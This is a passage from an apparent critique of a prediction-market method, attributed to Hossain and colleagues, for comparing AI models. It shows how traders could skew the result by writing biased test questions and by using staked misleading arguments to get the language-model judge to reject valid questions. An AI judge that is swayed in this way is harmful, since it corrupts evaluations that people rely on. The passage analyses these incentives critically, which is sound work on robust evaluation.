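where q is the previous forecast for the eventual winner, q′ is the trader's own, and β is an amount of money that falls to β′ as the evidence improves. If good questions reduce β from $100 to $99, a trader who leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged still earns 69 cents. With two models and a forecast of 95% for one of them, the same questions would earn about 20 cents on average, so evidence is worth most when the market is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues prove that with a high enough temperature, no trader can gain more than a chosen small amount by withholding evidence or giving a false forecast. With two models and a starting β of $100, the organiser loses at most about $69.

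These results assume that each trader starts with a fixed set of evidence and can hide some of it but not invent any. Test questions don't fit this assumption well, because a trader can write more of them. Suppose a trader who has bet on model A writes 400 valid questions that only A answers correctly, and each model answers 60% of the other 600 correctly. A then scores 76% and its rival 36%. At a temperature of 0.1, A's chance of winning is 98%, although the other 600 questions showed no difference between the models. The proposed measure of quality even encourages traders to write such questions, because it rewards questions that separate the models and gives no reward for questions that all of them answer correctly.

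The market also needs a judge to reject wrong, irrelevant or duplicate questions. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model rather than other traders, who might approve only evidence that helped their own bets. Traders who disagree with one of the judge's decisions can bid for the right to challenge it, stake money and submit a written argument. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the judge changes its decision, and loses the stake otherwise.

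Hossain and colleagues argue that traders won't challenge a decision unless they have reason to think it is wrong, because they would expect to gain nothing. This argument leaves out what traders may gain on their bets. Suppose the two models are tied, the temperature is 0.1 and a trader owns 10,000 shares of model A, each worth a dollar if A wins. Getting the judge to reject one valid question that only the rival answered correctly would raise A's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, making the shares worth about $25 more. If a misleading argument has an even chance of success, staking $20 on it is profitable on average, even without counting the reward.
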